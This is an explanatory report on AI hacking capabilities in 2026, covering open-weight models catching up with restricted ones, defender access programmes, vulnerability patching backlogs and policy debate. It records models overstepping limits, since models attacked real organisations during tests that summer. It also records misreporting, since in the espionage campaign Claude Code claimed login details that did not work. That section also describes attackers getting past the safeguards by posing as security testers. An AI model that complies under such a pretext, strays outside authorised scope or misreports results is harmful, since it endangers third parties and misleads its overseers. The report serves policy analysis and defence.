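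Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. Four publicly released closed models had already done so, the best two in six and seven of ten attempts. UK AISI / CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone gave it access, but they did not say how many months it lagged behind. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps, close to the 16 that UK AISI had reported for Opus 4.6, which is about five months older but never finished the attack.

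Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks on the simulated network. The testers ran the American models with their filters off, so the assessment compares each model's maximum ability. A criminal without special access can use only the filtered public versions of those models, and may already find a weaker open model more useful than a stronger closed one.

Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a separate test on a copy of the model that Irregular ran itself. Kimi K3 was the first open model to solve any of Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model had scored zero on them, and closed models began to solve them in early 2026. Kimi K3 solved nothing on FrontierCyber, where models look for unknown flaws in real products. Irregular thinks open models now lack reliability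 over long tasks more than they lack knowledge of hacking.

The Decoder suggests that distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers, may explain why Kimi K3 was so weak at exploits. This is plausible because closed models with filters produce few exploits to learn from. If it is right, the filters slow the spread of this skill to open models as well as blocking individual users. But the explanation is unconfirmed, and a developer can also train a model on exploits directly.

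### The models that followed

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026. By the company's own results, the model finds flaws about as well as Mythos 5 but lags clearly behind it at exploiting them. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. In a six-hour test on ExploitGym, GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247.

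Z.ai at first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Moonshot said it had reduced the offensive abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a version of Kimi K3 with much more training, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Moonshot launched the model in October and published its files in November.

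UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models on three ranges that are harder than The Last Ones. The first, Doing Life, is a small company network with basic protections. Martin reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026) that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Faisal reports in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (2026) that both failed all 12 attempts at Zero Energy. These samples are too small to rank the models, and either model could be moderately better than the other.

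Anthropic's restriction on Mythos 5 no longer keeps attackers from getting AI that can attack small networks like Doing Life. The restriction may still matter for exploit development, which UK AISI did not test in this comparison. Anthropic has also released two stronger versions of Mythos since June.

Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, and the institute did not need to jailbreak or modify it. Moonshot's changes may have made it worse at developing exploits, but it could still take over a small network, for about $42 per success.

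An attacker would have to own or rent specialised servers to run a model like Kimi K3 privately. Its 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up the model, would fill 2.8 terabytes of memory at one byte each.

### Why the estimates differ

Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) estimates the lag by finding when closed models reached GLM-5.3's level on Epoch AI's index of hacking benchmarks. Lyptus Research compared time horizons instead and found a lag of about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder.

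| Estimate | Open model | Basis | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 70 short tasks | 4 |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Almost 7 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Combined scale | About 4 |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Several | Time horizons | 5.7 |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Index of benchmarks | 6 to 7 |
| UK AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | New ranges | About 4.5 |

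The measured lag depends heavily on the choice of task. UK AISI's two July figures for the same model differ by almost three months, and Z.ai's results for GLM-5.3 suggest that the lag also varies between finding flaws and exploiting them. An index averages over these differences, so its result depends on which tests it includes.

The estimated lag also depends on which dates are compared. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out about four and a half months after Mythos 5, but the lag was closer to five months for anyone who had to wait for the model files. When UK AISI published its comparison in December, Mythos 5 was six months old. The lag behind the newest closed model grows every day until a better open model appears, so an estimate made just after an open release will usually be smaller than one made just before the next.

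It is unclear whether open models are slower to catch up in hacking than in other fields. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts their average lag in general ability since January 2026 at four months, less than its figure for hacking. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculates a general lag of 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro. But CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was further behind in general ability than in hacking, and that its general ability resembled that of a model six months older.

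### When a weaker model is good enough

An attacker doesn't always need the best model. In *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026), Albert Ziegler of XBOW, a company that tests security with AI, said that cheaper models are "crossing a certain threshold" of usefulness rather than catching up with the best ones. Six months earlier, he said, an open model on a long task "would just get lost". Now users can run an open model many times for the price of a single attempt with a frontier model.

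A full attempt at The Last Ones cost UK AISI about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, so the price of one Opus attempt would cover about 71 with V4-Pro. Repeated attempts won't help a model that can't get past a particular step, but one with a one-in-ten chance of finishing an attack would finish at least once in ten independent attempts about 65% of the time.

Open models can already do some damaging work cheaply. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes from six Firefox releases into working exploits before users received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release.

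### Why a lag does not predict the next jump

Evaluators can measure a lag only for a level of ability that open models have already reached. UK AISI warned in July that its estimate was not a prediction of whether open models would match the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Kimi K3.1 Pro's results suggest that an open model matched at least part of those jumps within about seven months.

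Progress between open releases has been uneven, so an average lag does not predict how much each release will improve. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, was only a modest improvement on the older open model DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in hacking. But ExploitBench scores for Z.ai's models rose from about 24% in June 2026 to 54.4% in August, though Z.ai reported the second figure itself.

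The same lag in months can also mean a larger or smaller gap in ability, depending on how fast models improve. UK AISI estimated in February that the length of task models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a closed model with a four-month lead can do tasks 1.8 times as long as an open model can, and one with a seven-month lead can do tasks 2.8 times as long. If progress were twice as fast, those figures would be about 3 and 8. The difference between what attackers and the best-equipped defenders can do could therefore grow even if the lag stays the same.

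Open models have yet to match GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026. Astra solved Zero Energy in every completed run, while Kimi K3.1 Pro failed 12 times. Kimi K3.1 Pro is far less reliable than Astra, though 12 failures don't prove that it could never succeed. If open models lag by four to seven months, an equivalent to Astra would arrive between January and April 2027. Martin reports that the NCSC expects open models to match today's best closed models sometime in 2027. Both estimates assume that open developers can reproduce whatever made Astra better and will publish the result.

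## How defenders are given access to restricted models

Defenders benefit from the months before open models catch up only if they can use the restricted models during that time. Anthropic and OpenAI let them use these models through trusted access programmes. A defender applies, and the company checks who they are and what work they do, then relaxes some safeguards for their account. In April 2026 only about 50 organisations could use Anthropic's strongest hacking model. By December an independent researcher with a paid subscription and a passport could apply, and Anthropic aimed to answer within two days.

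### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said that it did not plan to release the model to the public. According to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic judged that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and it did not yet have safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous output. It planned to test new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model first. It also expected similar models to spread before long, so it gave organisations that maintain important software access to Mythos Preview so that they could start fixing flaws.

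The model had already found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. The maintainers patched both. For many flaws that had no patch yet, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the details. When the company reveals the details, anyone can check that they match the hash. Until then, attackers learn nothing from it.

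The 11 launch partners were Google, Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services; the chip and network companies Nvidia, Broadcom and Cisco; the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the non-profit Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

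On 2 June Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in industries such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most of these partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners by how many people they affect is sensible when places are scarce, because a fix in widely used software protects everyone who installs it. But Anthropic also wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need access to the most advanced tools.

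By late May the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, most of them in their own software. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical. Some of the participating organisations reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026). This later total isn't limited to serious flaws, so comparing it with the May total doesn't show how fast the work grew. Neither total shows how many flaws the partners fixed.

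### How an application works

On 6 October Anthropic opened a larger scheme with three levels of access and began moving the Glasswing members into the highest level. All three levels include the Mythos models. The table follows the terms in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. A penetration test is an attack on a system to find weaknesses, done with the owner's permission.

| Level | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
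|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, checking whether a flaw is real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Penetration tests, exploit development | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Penetration tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. Everyone describes the work they want to do.

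Red Team Access requires more evidence. A testing firm can qualify with a professional accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without either needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and proof of recent client work. A company's own testing team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access.

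These checks are better at confirming who applicants are than at predicting what they will do once approved. They also don't help if someone steals an approved account, so Anthropic sets rules for how users log in. From 15 December even the lowest level requires phishing-resistant login, and it no longer allows long-lived access keys, which a thief could keep using.

Anthropic has also published reasons for turning an organisation down. It considers whether someone could force the organisation to hand over its access, and it is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

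Approval removes only some of the restrictions. Anthropic still prohibits extortion, mass destruction of data and attacks that knock services offline, at every level of access. Its safeguards in other fields, such as biology, also stay on. Approved users may still be refused, because the filters sometimes block permitted work.

By default, Anthropic keeps records of what users do, and people review the activity that its automated systems flag. This is awkward for security teams because their records can include flaws that nobody has fixed yet. Some organisations are exempt from data retention, which leaves Anthropic less to examine if it later suspects misuse. The company is preparing a system that would let eligible customers keep the records in cloud storage they control.

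Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time, at its sole discretion, if it sees activity that violates its policies. If an organisation on Anthropic's developer platform exceeds its user limit, it automatically loses access in every workspace until it is back within the limit.

A two-day wait is short for planned work but long during a break-in. Hugging Face, for example, joined OpenAI's programme only after its July break-in. A security team that expects to need these models has good reason to apply before one happens.

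### OpenAI's programme and its cyber models

OpenAI began earlier, announcing a pilot on 5 February in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), when its strongest hacking model was GPT-5.3-Codex. In May it added GPT-5.5-Cyber for defenders of critical infrastructure. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) explains that this version differed from the ordinary GPT-5.5 mainly in refusing fewer security requests, and that OpenAI did not expect it to score higher on every test.

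In August OpenAI split its programme, now called Daybreak, into two levels. Daybreak Blue gives defenders the general-purpose models without the filters that normally screen requests about hacking. The models still refuse some requests because OpenAI trained them to. Daybreak Red offers models that OpenAI trained to refuse fewer requests and to do better at some specialised tasks.

OpenAI measured the difference with requests for advanced help, such as developing a chain of exploits. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives the share that each version completed:

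| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

For this kind of request, nearly all of the change came from training rather than from removing the filters. Blue can still be useful, because it is meant for ordinary defensive work such as reviewing code and checking patches. The test also measures willingness more than skill. On another OpenAI test, which scored models on finding flaws and reporting them well, GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI thinks this was because GPT-5.6-Cyber sometimes wrote shorter, less detailed reports.

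OpenAI's checks resemble Anthropic's. It verifies users' identities, monitors their use and requires them to make legal declarations about their work. Users may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test. Since 1 September, individuals have also had to log in with a hardware security key, a small physical device, so a stolen password alone is not enough to get in. OpenAI says a contract or purchase does not guarantee access to its specialised model.

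By late 2026 OpenAI's specialised model was GPT-6 Cyber, announced on 5 November. It is based on GPT-6 Astra, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model built to keep vulnerability research* (Riley, 2026). OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes it as a model for finding exploitable flaws and developing fixes, trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. That training matters as much as vetting users, because a model that refuses very little could stray onto someone else's system and cause harm even when an honest defender is using it. Models had already attacked real organisations during tests that summer.

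### Firefox, from discovery to patch

Mozilla tested Mythos Preview on the code of its Firefox browser. According to Anthropic, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities while working on Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with the older Claude Opus 4.6. The stronger model probably explains much of the increase, but Mozilla may also have searched more of the code or spent more on the search.

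The case went well partly because Mozilla controlled nearly every step. It knows the code, can judge whether a report is right, writes the fix and sends out the update, so it did not have to persuade anyone outside the organisation to review the 271 reports.

Even so, the fixes did not protect users until they installed the new version. GLM-5.3's exploits for flaws already fixed in Firefox show that a cheap open model can write an exploit before users receive the update. Developers therefore have to deliver fixes quickly, as well as find and fix flaws quickly.

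### Flaws found faster than people can fix them

The same process works much less smoothly in open-source software, where the person who finds a flaw usually can't repair it alone. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects that much of the internet depends on. The scan flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities, of which the model rated 6,202 as high or critical severity. Anthropic's figures as of 22 May 2026 show how many of these serious vulnerabilities got through each stage.

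| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Assessed by people | 1,752 |
| Real vulnerabilities | 1,587 |
| Real, and confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers as high or critical | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The flaws the model identified were real in 91% of the assessed cases, but only 62% of the assessed flaws were as serious as the model had estimated. The 530 reports include some unconfirmed flaws, because some maintainers asked to receive reports without an outside check first.

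Most of the delay came from human work. Six security firms, and sometimes Anthropic, reproduced each flaw and reassessed its severity. Someone then looked for an existing fix and wrote a detailed report. Maintainers then had to understand the problem and write a patch that did not break anything else. Several told Anthropic that they had little capacity to spare, partly because they were already dealing with many poor AI-generated reports from elsewhere. Some asked the company to slow down.

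Anthropic says serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch. If that average covers only flaws that already had a patch, it is too low, because it leaves out the slowest cases.

The count of 75 also makes progress look slower than it was. Researchers normally give maintainers 90 days to act before publishing a flaw, and most of that time had not yet passed. Some maintainers also fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic probably missed some patches.

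The results were similar for flaws of all severities combined. According to a note from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 findings to 281 open-source projects by the same date, and 97 of them, about 6%, had confirmed patches. The note also puts the patched share of all discoveries below 1%. That figure is a misleading measure of the whole project because it excludes any repairs the partners made to their own software.

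Security researcher Bruce Schneier was more critical. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" and objected that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, but outsiders could not check its totals in the meantime. Later disclosures only partly solved this. The security company VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public ledger of findings after five months and found many discrepancies. Anthropic had updated the ledger only twice, in bulk, and the listed dates did not show when it had revealed each finding. VulnCheck still considered AI tools extremely valuable for finding flaws, so its criticism concerns the records more than the models' ability.

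Organisations repairing their own code moved faster than open-source projects. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, a product that scans code and suggests fixes, customers used the public model Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic attributes the speed to companies fixing their own software without relying on volunteers or a disclosure process. A stronger model is therefore unlikely to remove the delay in open-source software unless it also does some of the checking and patching.

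Both companies have moved toward helping defenders fix vulnerabilities. Many Glasswing partners now use Mythos models to write patches and to check new code before release. OpenAI wrote that vulnerability reports "on their own, do not protect anyone" and that it was investing in the later steps, such as testing patches and helping teams install them.

### What governments add

The US government uses these models and influences who else gets them. On 30 November Anthropic made Mythos 5.2 available to verified public-sector security teams through a part of Amazon's cloud that US citizens operate. This was the first place approved customers could use a Mythos model on work subject to US controls on military technology. Booz Allen, a large government contractor, had already used Mythos Preview in the earlier programme. One analyst reviewed eight systems in 12 days, work the company says would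 otherwise have taken a larger team several months.

The software vulnerability clearinghouse that Trump's June order set up may help coordinate this scanning. Defenders who scan the same software with similar models are likely to find some of the same flaws. The clearinghouse could combine their reports and put the most dangerous flaws first, which would spare maintainers some duplicate work but would not by itself give them more time to write patches.

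The NCSC joined the Five Eyes call for organisations to search their own software with AI. It also publishes basic security controls, which Anthropic recommends because measures such as stronger logins and good record-keeping still help when a patch arrives late.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, took a more open approach in an earlier project, the AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025. Teams built systems that found and repaired flaws in open-source software without human help. DARPA reported that in the final, the systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws and produced patches for 11. The systems patched a much larger share of what they found than open-source maintainers did in Glasswing's first weeks, but a contest can accept a patch as soon as it passes the tests, while maintainers have to maintain the changed code for years.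 The finalists released their systems as open-source software, so defenders can use them without a company's approval.

### Small organisations and volunteers

Glasswing's selection criteria favoured organisations whose software reaches many people. A small hospital or town council benefits when its suppliers fix their products, but those fixes don't cover software it wrote itself or mistakes in its network setup. Since October, such organisations have been able to apply for Defense Access, but they still need someone who can use the model, judge the findings and make the repairs.

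Security firms can use restricted models on behalf of their customers. In June OpenAI began letting approved vendors use GPT-5.5 with trusted access in products and services for their customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). Its partners in the scheme include IBM, Accenture and NCC Group. Anthropic requires separate approval for each service. A firm's staff may use the model for a customer, but the customer can't give the model instructions or see its unedited answers. By December Anthropic was also accepting applications for defensive products built on its models, but not for products that let customers prompt the model directly.

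Control over access gives Anthropic and OpenAI considerable power over the security industry. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that security firms used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, but now access to models matters too. Anthropic and OpenAI also sell security products, so they may be deciding whether a competitor can use the model it needs. Published criteria limit favouritism, but the company still makes the final decision.

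Money is less of an obstacle than it was. In August, Anthropic announced a $35 million fund for open-source security (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*). OpenAI's *Daybreak* offers defenders $1 billion in credits. But The Next Web (2026) observes that credits "are not maintainers". A fund that pays for model usage helps projects that already have people to run the model. A volunteer who has asked for fewer reports may have little use for a tool that produces more, unless it can also fix the bugs.

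Since 11 September, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required organisations that support open-source projects to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. They don't face penalties for failing to report, but the requirement adds work for organisations with few staff.

### Defenders outside the United States

Most of Glasswing's first 50 or so partners were American companies, according to The Manila Times' *Anthropic expands access to powerful Mythos AI model* (2026). The June expansion reached more countries. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also received access. The Next Web reports that Europe got access to Mythos only after a standoff.

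When the US government began to lift its June restrictions on Anthropic's newest models, selected US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 a few days before defenders abroad. Foreign defenders, such as hospitals and banks, had no influence over how long they would have to wait.

Foreign organisations can apply to Anthropic's current programme, and the company says it is working with the US government to make more of them eligible. The US government helps review every applicant for Specialized Access, which covers the riskiest tests of systems such as power grids and payments between banks. A European grid operator can still get Defense Access, which Anthropic considers enough for most operators of critical infrastructure. But if it wants the model to test its control systems as an attacker would, its application depends partly on US officials, who also have to consider their own country's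 interests.

Defenders who can't get access to a restricted model can use an open one instead. Hugging Face did this when commercial models blocked its investigation. No government or developer can switch off a copy that a defender runs on its own computers. But the defender has to accept a weaker model and pay for the hardware, and it gets no head start over attackers, who can download the same files on the same day.

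## Whether early access favours defenders

Trusted access programmes give vetted defenders a few months with a model before attackers have anything as good. The benefit of this head start depends on how quickly defenders can fix the flaws they find, and on whether attackers need the restricted model at all. People who accept the same test results disagree about both points, and therefore about who should get the strongest models.

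### Three positions on access

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026 so that vetted defenders could use it first. A fix in widely used software also protects people who will never use an AI model, so a few well-chosen users can protect many others, but only if they start before attackers do. Tidy reports in *AI hacking tools like Mythos can be 'net positive'* that Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, saw such tools as a possible "net positive" for security if they are secured.

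Ondrejka (2026), in *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It*, argues that many more defenders should get verified access. His main example is Hugging Face, which turned to an open Chinese model in July after commercial models blocked its investigation. Its staff then used that model to work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that usually takes days. Ondrejka objects that American defenders have to go through authorisation, procurement and audit, while attackers avoid these rules by using stolen accounts, leaked models or foreign software.

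He accepts that the filters address a real danger. An intruder could steal an approved defender's login, and he thinks an access scheme has to show that its benefits outweigh that risk. He is also chief technology officer of Onebrief, which makes planning software for military commands, and he acknowledges a commercial interest in the access rules. The Hugging Face case is good evidence that ordinary filters can obstruct an urgent investigation, but weaker evidence that defenders need the very best models, because the model used in the investigation was about four months behind them.

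Supporters of opening the models widely point to the number of defenders. Even Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of them would probably need the most advanced tools. Many will never apply for access, and a school's only IT technician may not know that an access programme exists. Supporters also argue that every check slows down honest users more than dishonest ones, because criminals don't wait for approval.

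A guest commentary published by RUSI supports one premise of this argument, that the ability will spread anyway. It cites OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Cyber and a vulnerability-finding system from China's 360 Digital Security Group, and concludes that capabilities like Mythos's are likely to spread. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge came closest to the policy itself, because its finalists publicly released their systems for finding and repairing flaws so that anyone could use them.

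Wide release is hardest to reverse if it includes the model's files. Attackers also benefit from wide release more easily than defenders do. One skilled criminal can use a published model against thousands of organisations, while each of those organisations needs its own person who can run the model and act on what it finds. The people vetting leaves out often have the least time to use the tool.

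The US government has reportedly held the third position, that developers should slow or withhold the capability itself, at least for codebreaking. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the Trump administration asked AI companies to pause work on mathematics that could help break encryption, and that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the results. The argument is strongest where repairs take years, because a head start of a few months is too short. Not developing the capability also avoids the risk that someone steals or misuses it. Vetting leaves that risk in place because it assumes that a company can keep control of its model and its findings, which the break-ins during testing in the summer of 2026 gave reason to doubt.

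A pause binds only those who agree to it. Removing one dangerous skill from a model is also hard, as Moonshot's attempt with Kimi K3.1 Pro showed. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models and that the NSA sometimes slows unreleased ones, so the government may already be doing some of this in secret.

Much of the disagreement is about how long repairs take and how long attackers go without a comparable model. Early access is very valuable if a company can fix its product in two weeks and attackers are five months behind, but much less valuable if the repair takes five years. If attackers already have a model that is good enough, restricting access mostly delays defenders.

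### NCSC's case for defenders and Chismon's case against

In March 2026 NCSC and UK AISI published a post arguing that defenders could keep an advantage if they prepared. UK AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* lists three defensive uses of AI: making systems harder to attack, detecting and investigating threats, and automating the response. *Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities*, a set of notes on the post, gives the reasoning. Defenders can "shape the battlefield" by configuring and monitoring their own systems, while attackers have to work with whatever they find. Defenders also need to catch an intruder only once, at any step of the attack, and they can share what they learn openly.

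Any advantage to defenders shrinks if attackers adopt AI more effectively, if an organisation's basic security is poor, or if it installs AI security tools carelessly and so gives attackers a new way in. The NCSC therefore recommended routine preparation, such as keeping an accurate list of every computer an organisation owns and good records of what happens on them, which AI systems need to spot intruders.

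David Chismon, NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, gave a gloomier account in the September NCSC post *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026). *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) sets out his argument, which begins with a maxim he credits to security researcher Halvar Flake that the attacker's problems are always technical and the defender's are always political.

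An attacker's AI agent gets a clear signal when it succeeds, because the exploit works or the malware contacts the attacker's server. If it fails, it loses little by trying something else. Defenders often have no such signal, because a quiet network may be secure or may contain an intruder nobody has noticed. They also act on systems that people are using. A faulty patch can cut off remote access for a whole company, and a badly written firewall rule can stop part of the business from working. Someone therefore has to weigh each action and answer for it, so defenders can act only as fast as that person can decide. Chismon concluded that defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can".

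Larger token budgets helped models on UK AISI's hacking tasks but not on a healthcare test, which supports the point about clear signals. An attacker can get more success by spending more money, but a defender of a live network often can't.

Chismon's argument is weaker for software that has not yet been released. Its developer can run a proposed patch against a set of tests, and a mistake at that stage disrupts nobody. The systems in DARPA's contest found and patched flaws without human help under roughly those conditions. Early access to a strong model should therefore help a software maker more than it helps hospital staff, who have to decide when to install the maker's patch.

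Although the two NCSC posts reach different conclusions, both warn that an automated response can do more damage than the attack that prompted it, and both tell organisations to keep improving ordinary security. Chismon also expects defenders to benefit from AI. He suggests starting with low-risk uses, such as summarising threat reports for human analysts, and judging other uses by their reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility.

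Chismon disagrees with the March post about how much control of a network helps defenders. In the March post, defenders' main advantage is that they can change the network. Chismon says each change is also a risk that somebody has to accept, so defenders may be unable to make changes quickly. He also says attackers are already making more effective use of AI, which the March post described only as a danger. If he is right, defenders' advantage has already begun to shrink, and better access to models would not restore it, because defenders are held back more by the difficulty of acting safely than by a shortage of good models.

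NCSC has not settled on the pessimistic view. Futurescot reports that in July NCSC saw the potential for frontier AI to shift the balance in favour of attackers. But in its annual review, published six weeks after Chismon's post, NCSC wrote that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders", though this was "not a given" and would take investment and disciplined adoption, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. The two statements are compatible if defenders mostly lack the advantage now but could have it in a few years. The Five Eyes agencies hinted at the same sequence in June, when they wrote that AI would improve defence "over time" but was already speeding up threats.

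The British government is spending money to close the gap. Martin reports that officials planned DROMOS as a four-week pilot of frontier AI, then expanded it into live government systems, where it found hundreds of potential security issues, some of them critical. The government has also set aside £70 million for a centre that will look for vulnerabilities across critical infrastructure, and £60 million for the first phase of Cyber Shield, a planned national network of defensive AI agents. The DROMOS results are encouraging evidence about finding weaknesses, but Cyber Shield has a harder task because its agents are supposed to block attacks on live systems, and Chismon says nobody yet knows how to make such actions safe enough.

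### What real attacks have shown so far

Criminals were using AI to run attacks before any company restricted a model for its hacking ability. In August 2025 Anthropic disclosed that one person had used Claude Code, its programming tool, to steal data from 17 organisations and extort money from them. SmarterArticles' *No Attacker, No Provider* (2026) describes how the attacker used the model for advice and to carry out much of the work over about three months. Some of the ransom demands exceeded $500,000.

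In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code to target about 30 organisations and got into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in only for a few important decisions. The operators persuaded the model to help partly by pretending to work for a security firm testing its clients' defences. The model also made mistakes, such as claiming to have login details that did not work.

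The campaign shows that a commercial model with safeguards could do most of the work in a real intrusion a year before the Astra models solved Zero Energy. It also shows why companies later began to check identities, since the attackers got past the safeguards partly by falsely claiming to be defenders. It can't show how common such attacks were, because Anthropic sees only what happens on its own service, and an attacker who runs an open model privately leaves no record with any developer. Anthropic also made the estimate of the model's share of the work itself, and that estimate doesn't show how many organisations the attackers would have broken into without AI.

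The most visible change in 2026 was in defence. Martin reports that software makers issued patches at record rates between the Five Eyes warning in June and September, with no comparable rise in observed attacks. In early November Horne said that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in the previous month. Experts had still not seen a matching rise in exploitation.

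This is what one would expect if early access had worked, but other explanations also fit. Attackers may have been slow to adopt the new tools, as they may have been with phishing after ChatGPT came out. They may have broken into networks without anyone noticing yet. Or they may have had little use for newly discovered flaws while so many old ones remained unpatched. The number of patches also measures what software makers released, not what their customers installed, and a record number of updates can leave an overstretched IT team further behind.

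By late November, NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. In the NCSC post *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), Chismon and two colleagues described attackers who combined software written for authorised security testing with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial models. One of these testing tools, Artex, was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October. Faisal (2026), in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*, adds that some attacks caused downtime and others gave attackers a foothold for later use.

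These attacks exploited no new weaknesses. The agents used tools that a typical attacker already had, but the agents worked faster, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run. They were also easy to detect, although NCSC warned that future tools might be stealthier. NCSC judged that basic security measures could have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

The "marked rise" seems to contradict Martin's report three weeks earlier that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the patches, but the two may describe different things. More attackers could be using AI without the total number of attacks rising much, and attacks through old weaknesses would not count as exploitation of the flaws that companies had just patched. Without a published count, the size of the rise is also unclear. If very few attacks had involved AI before September, a small number of new ones would be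 a marked rise.

The attackers did not need Mythos or Astra, so restricting those models could not have prevented these attacks. Early access to a better model would not have helped the defenders much either, because finding new flaws does little to protect an organisation with a forgotten password or an unprotected server. But successful restrictions would also result in attacks that use no new flaws. NCSC also learns about attacks largely from victims who have noticed them, so its reports are least likely to include careful intruders who use previously unknown exploits.

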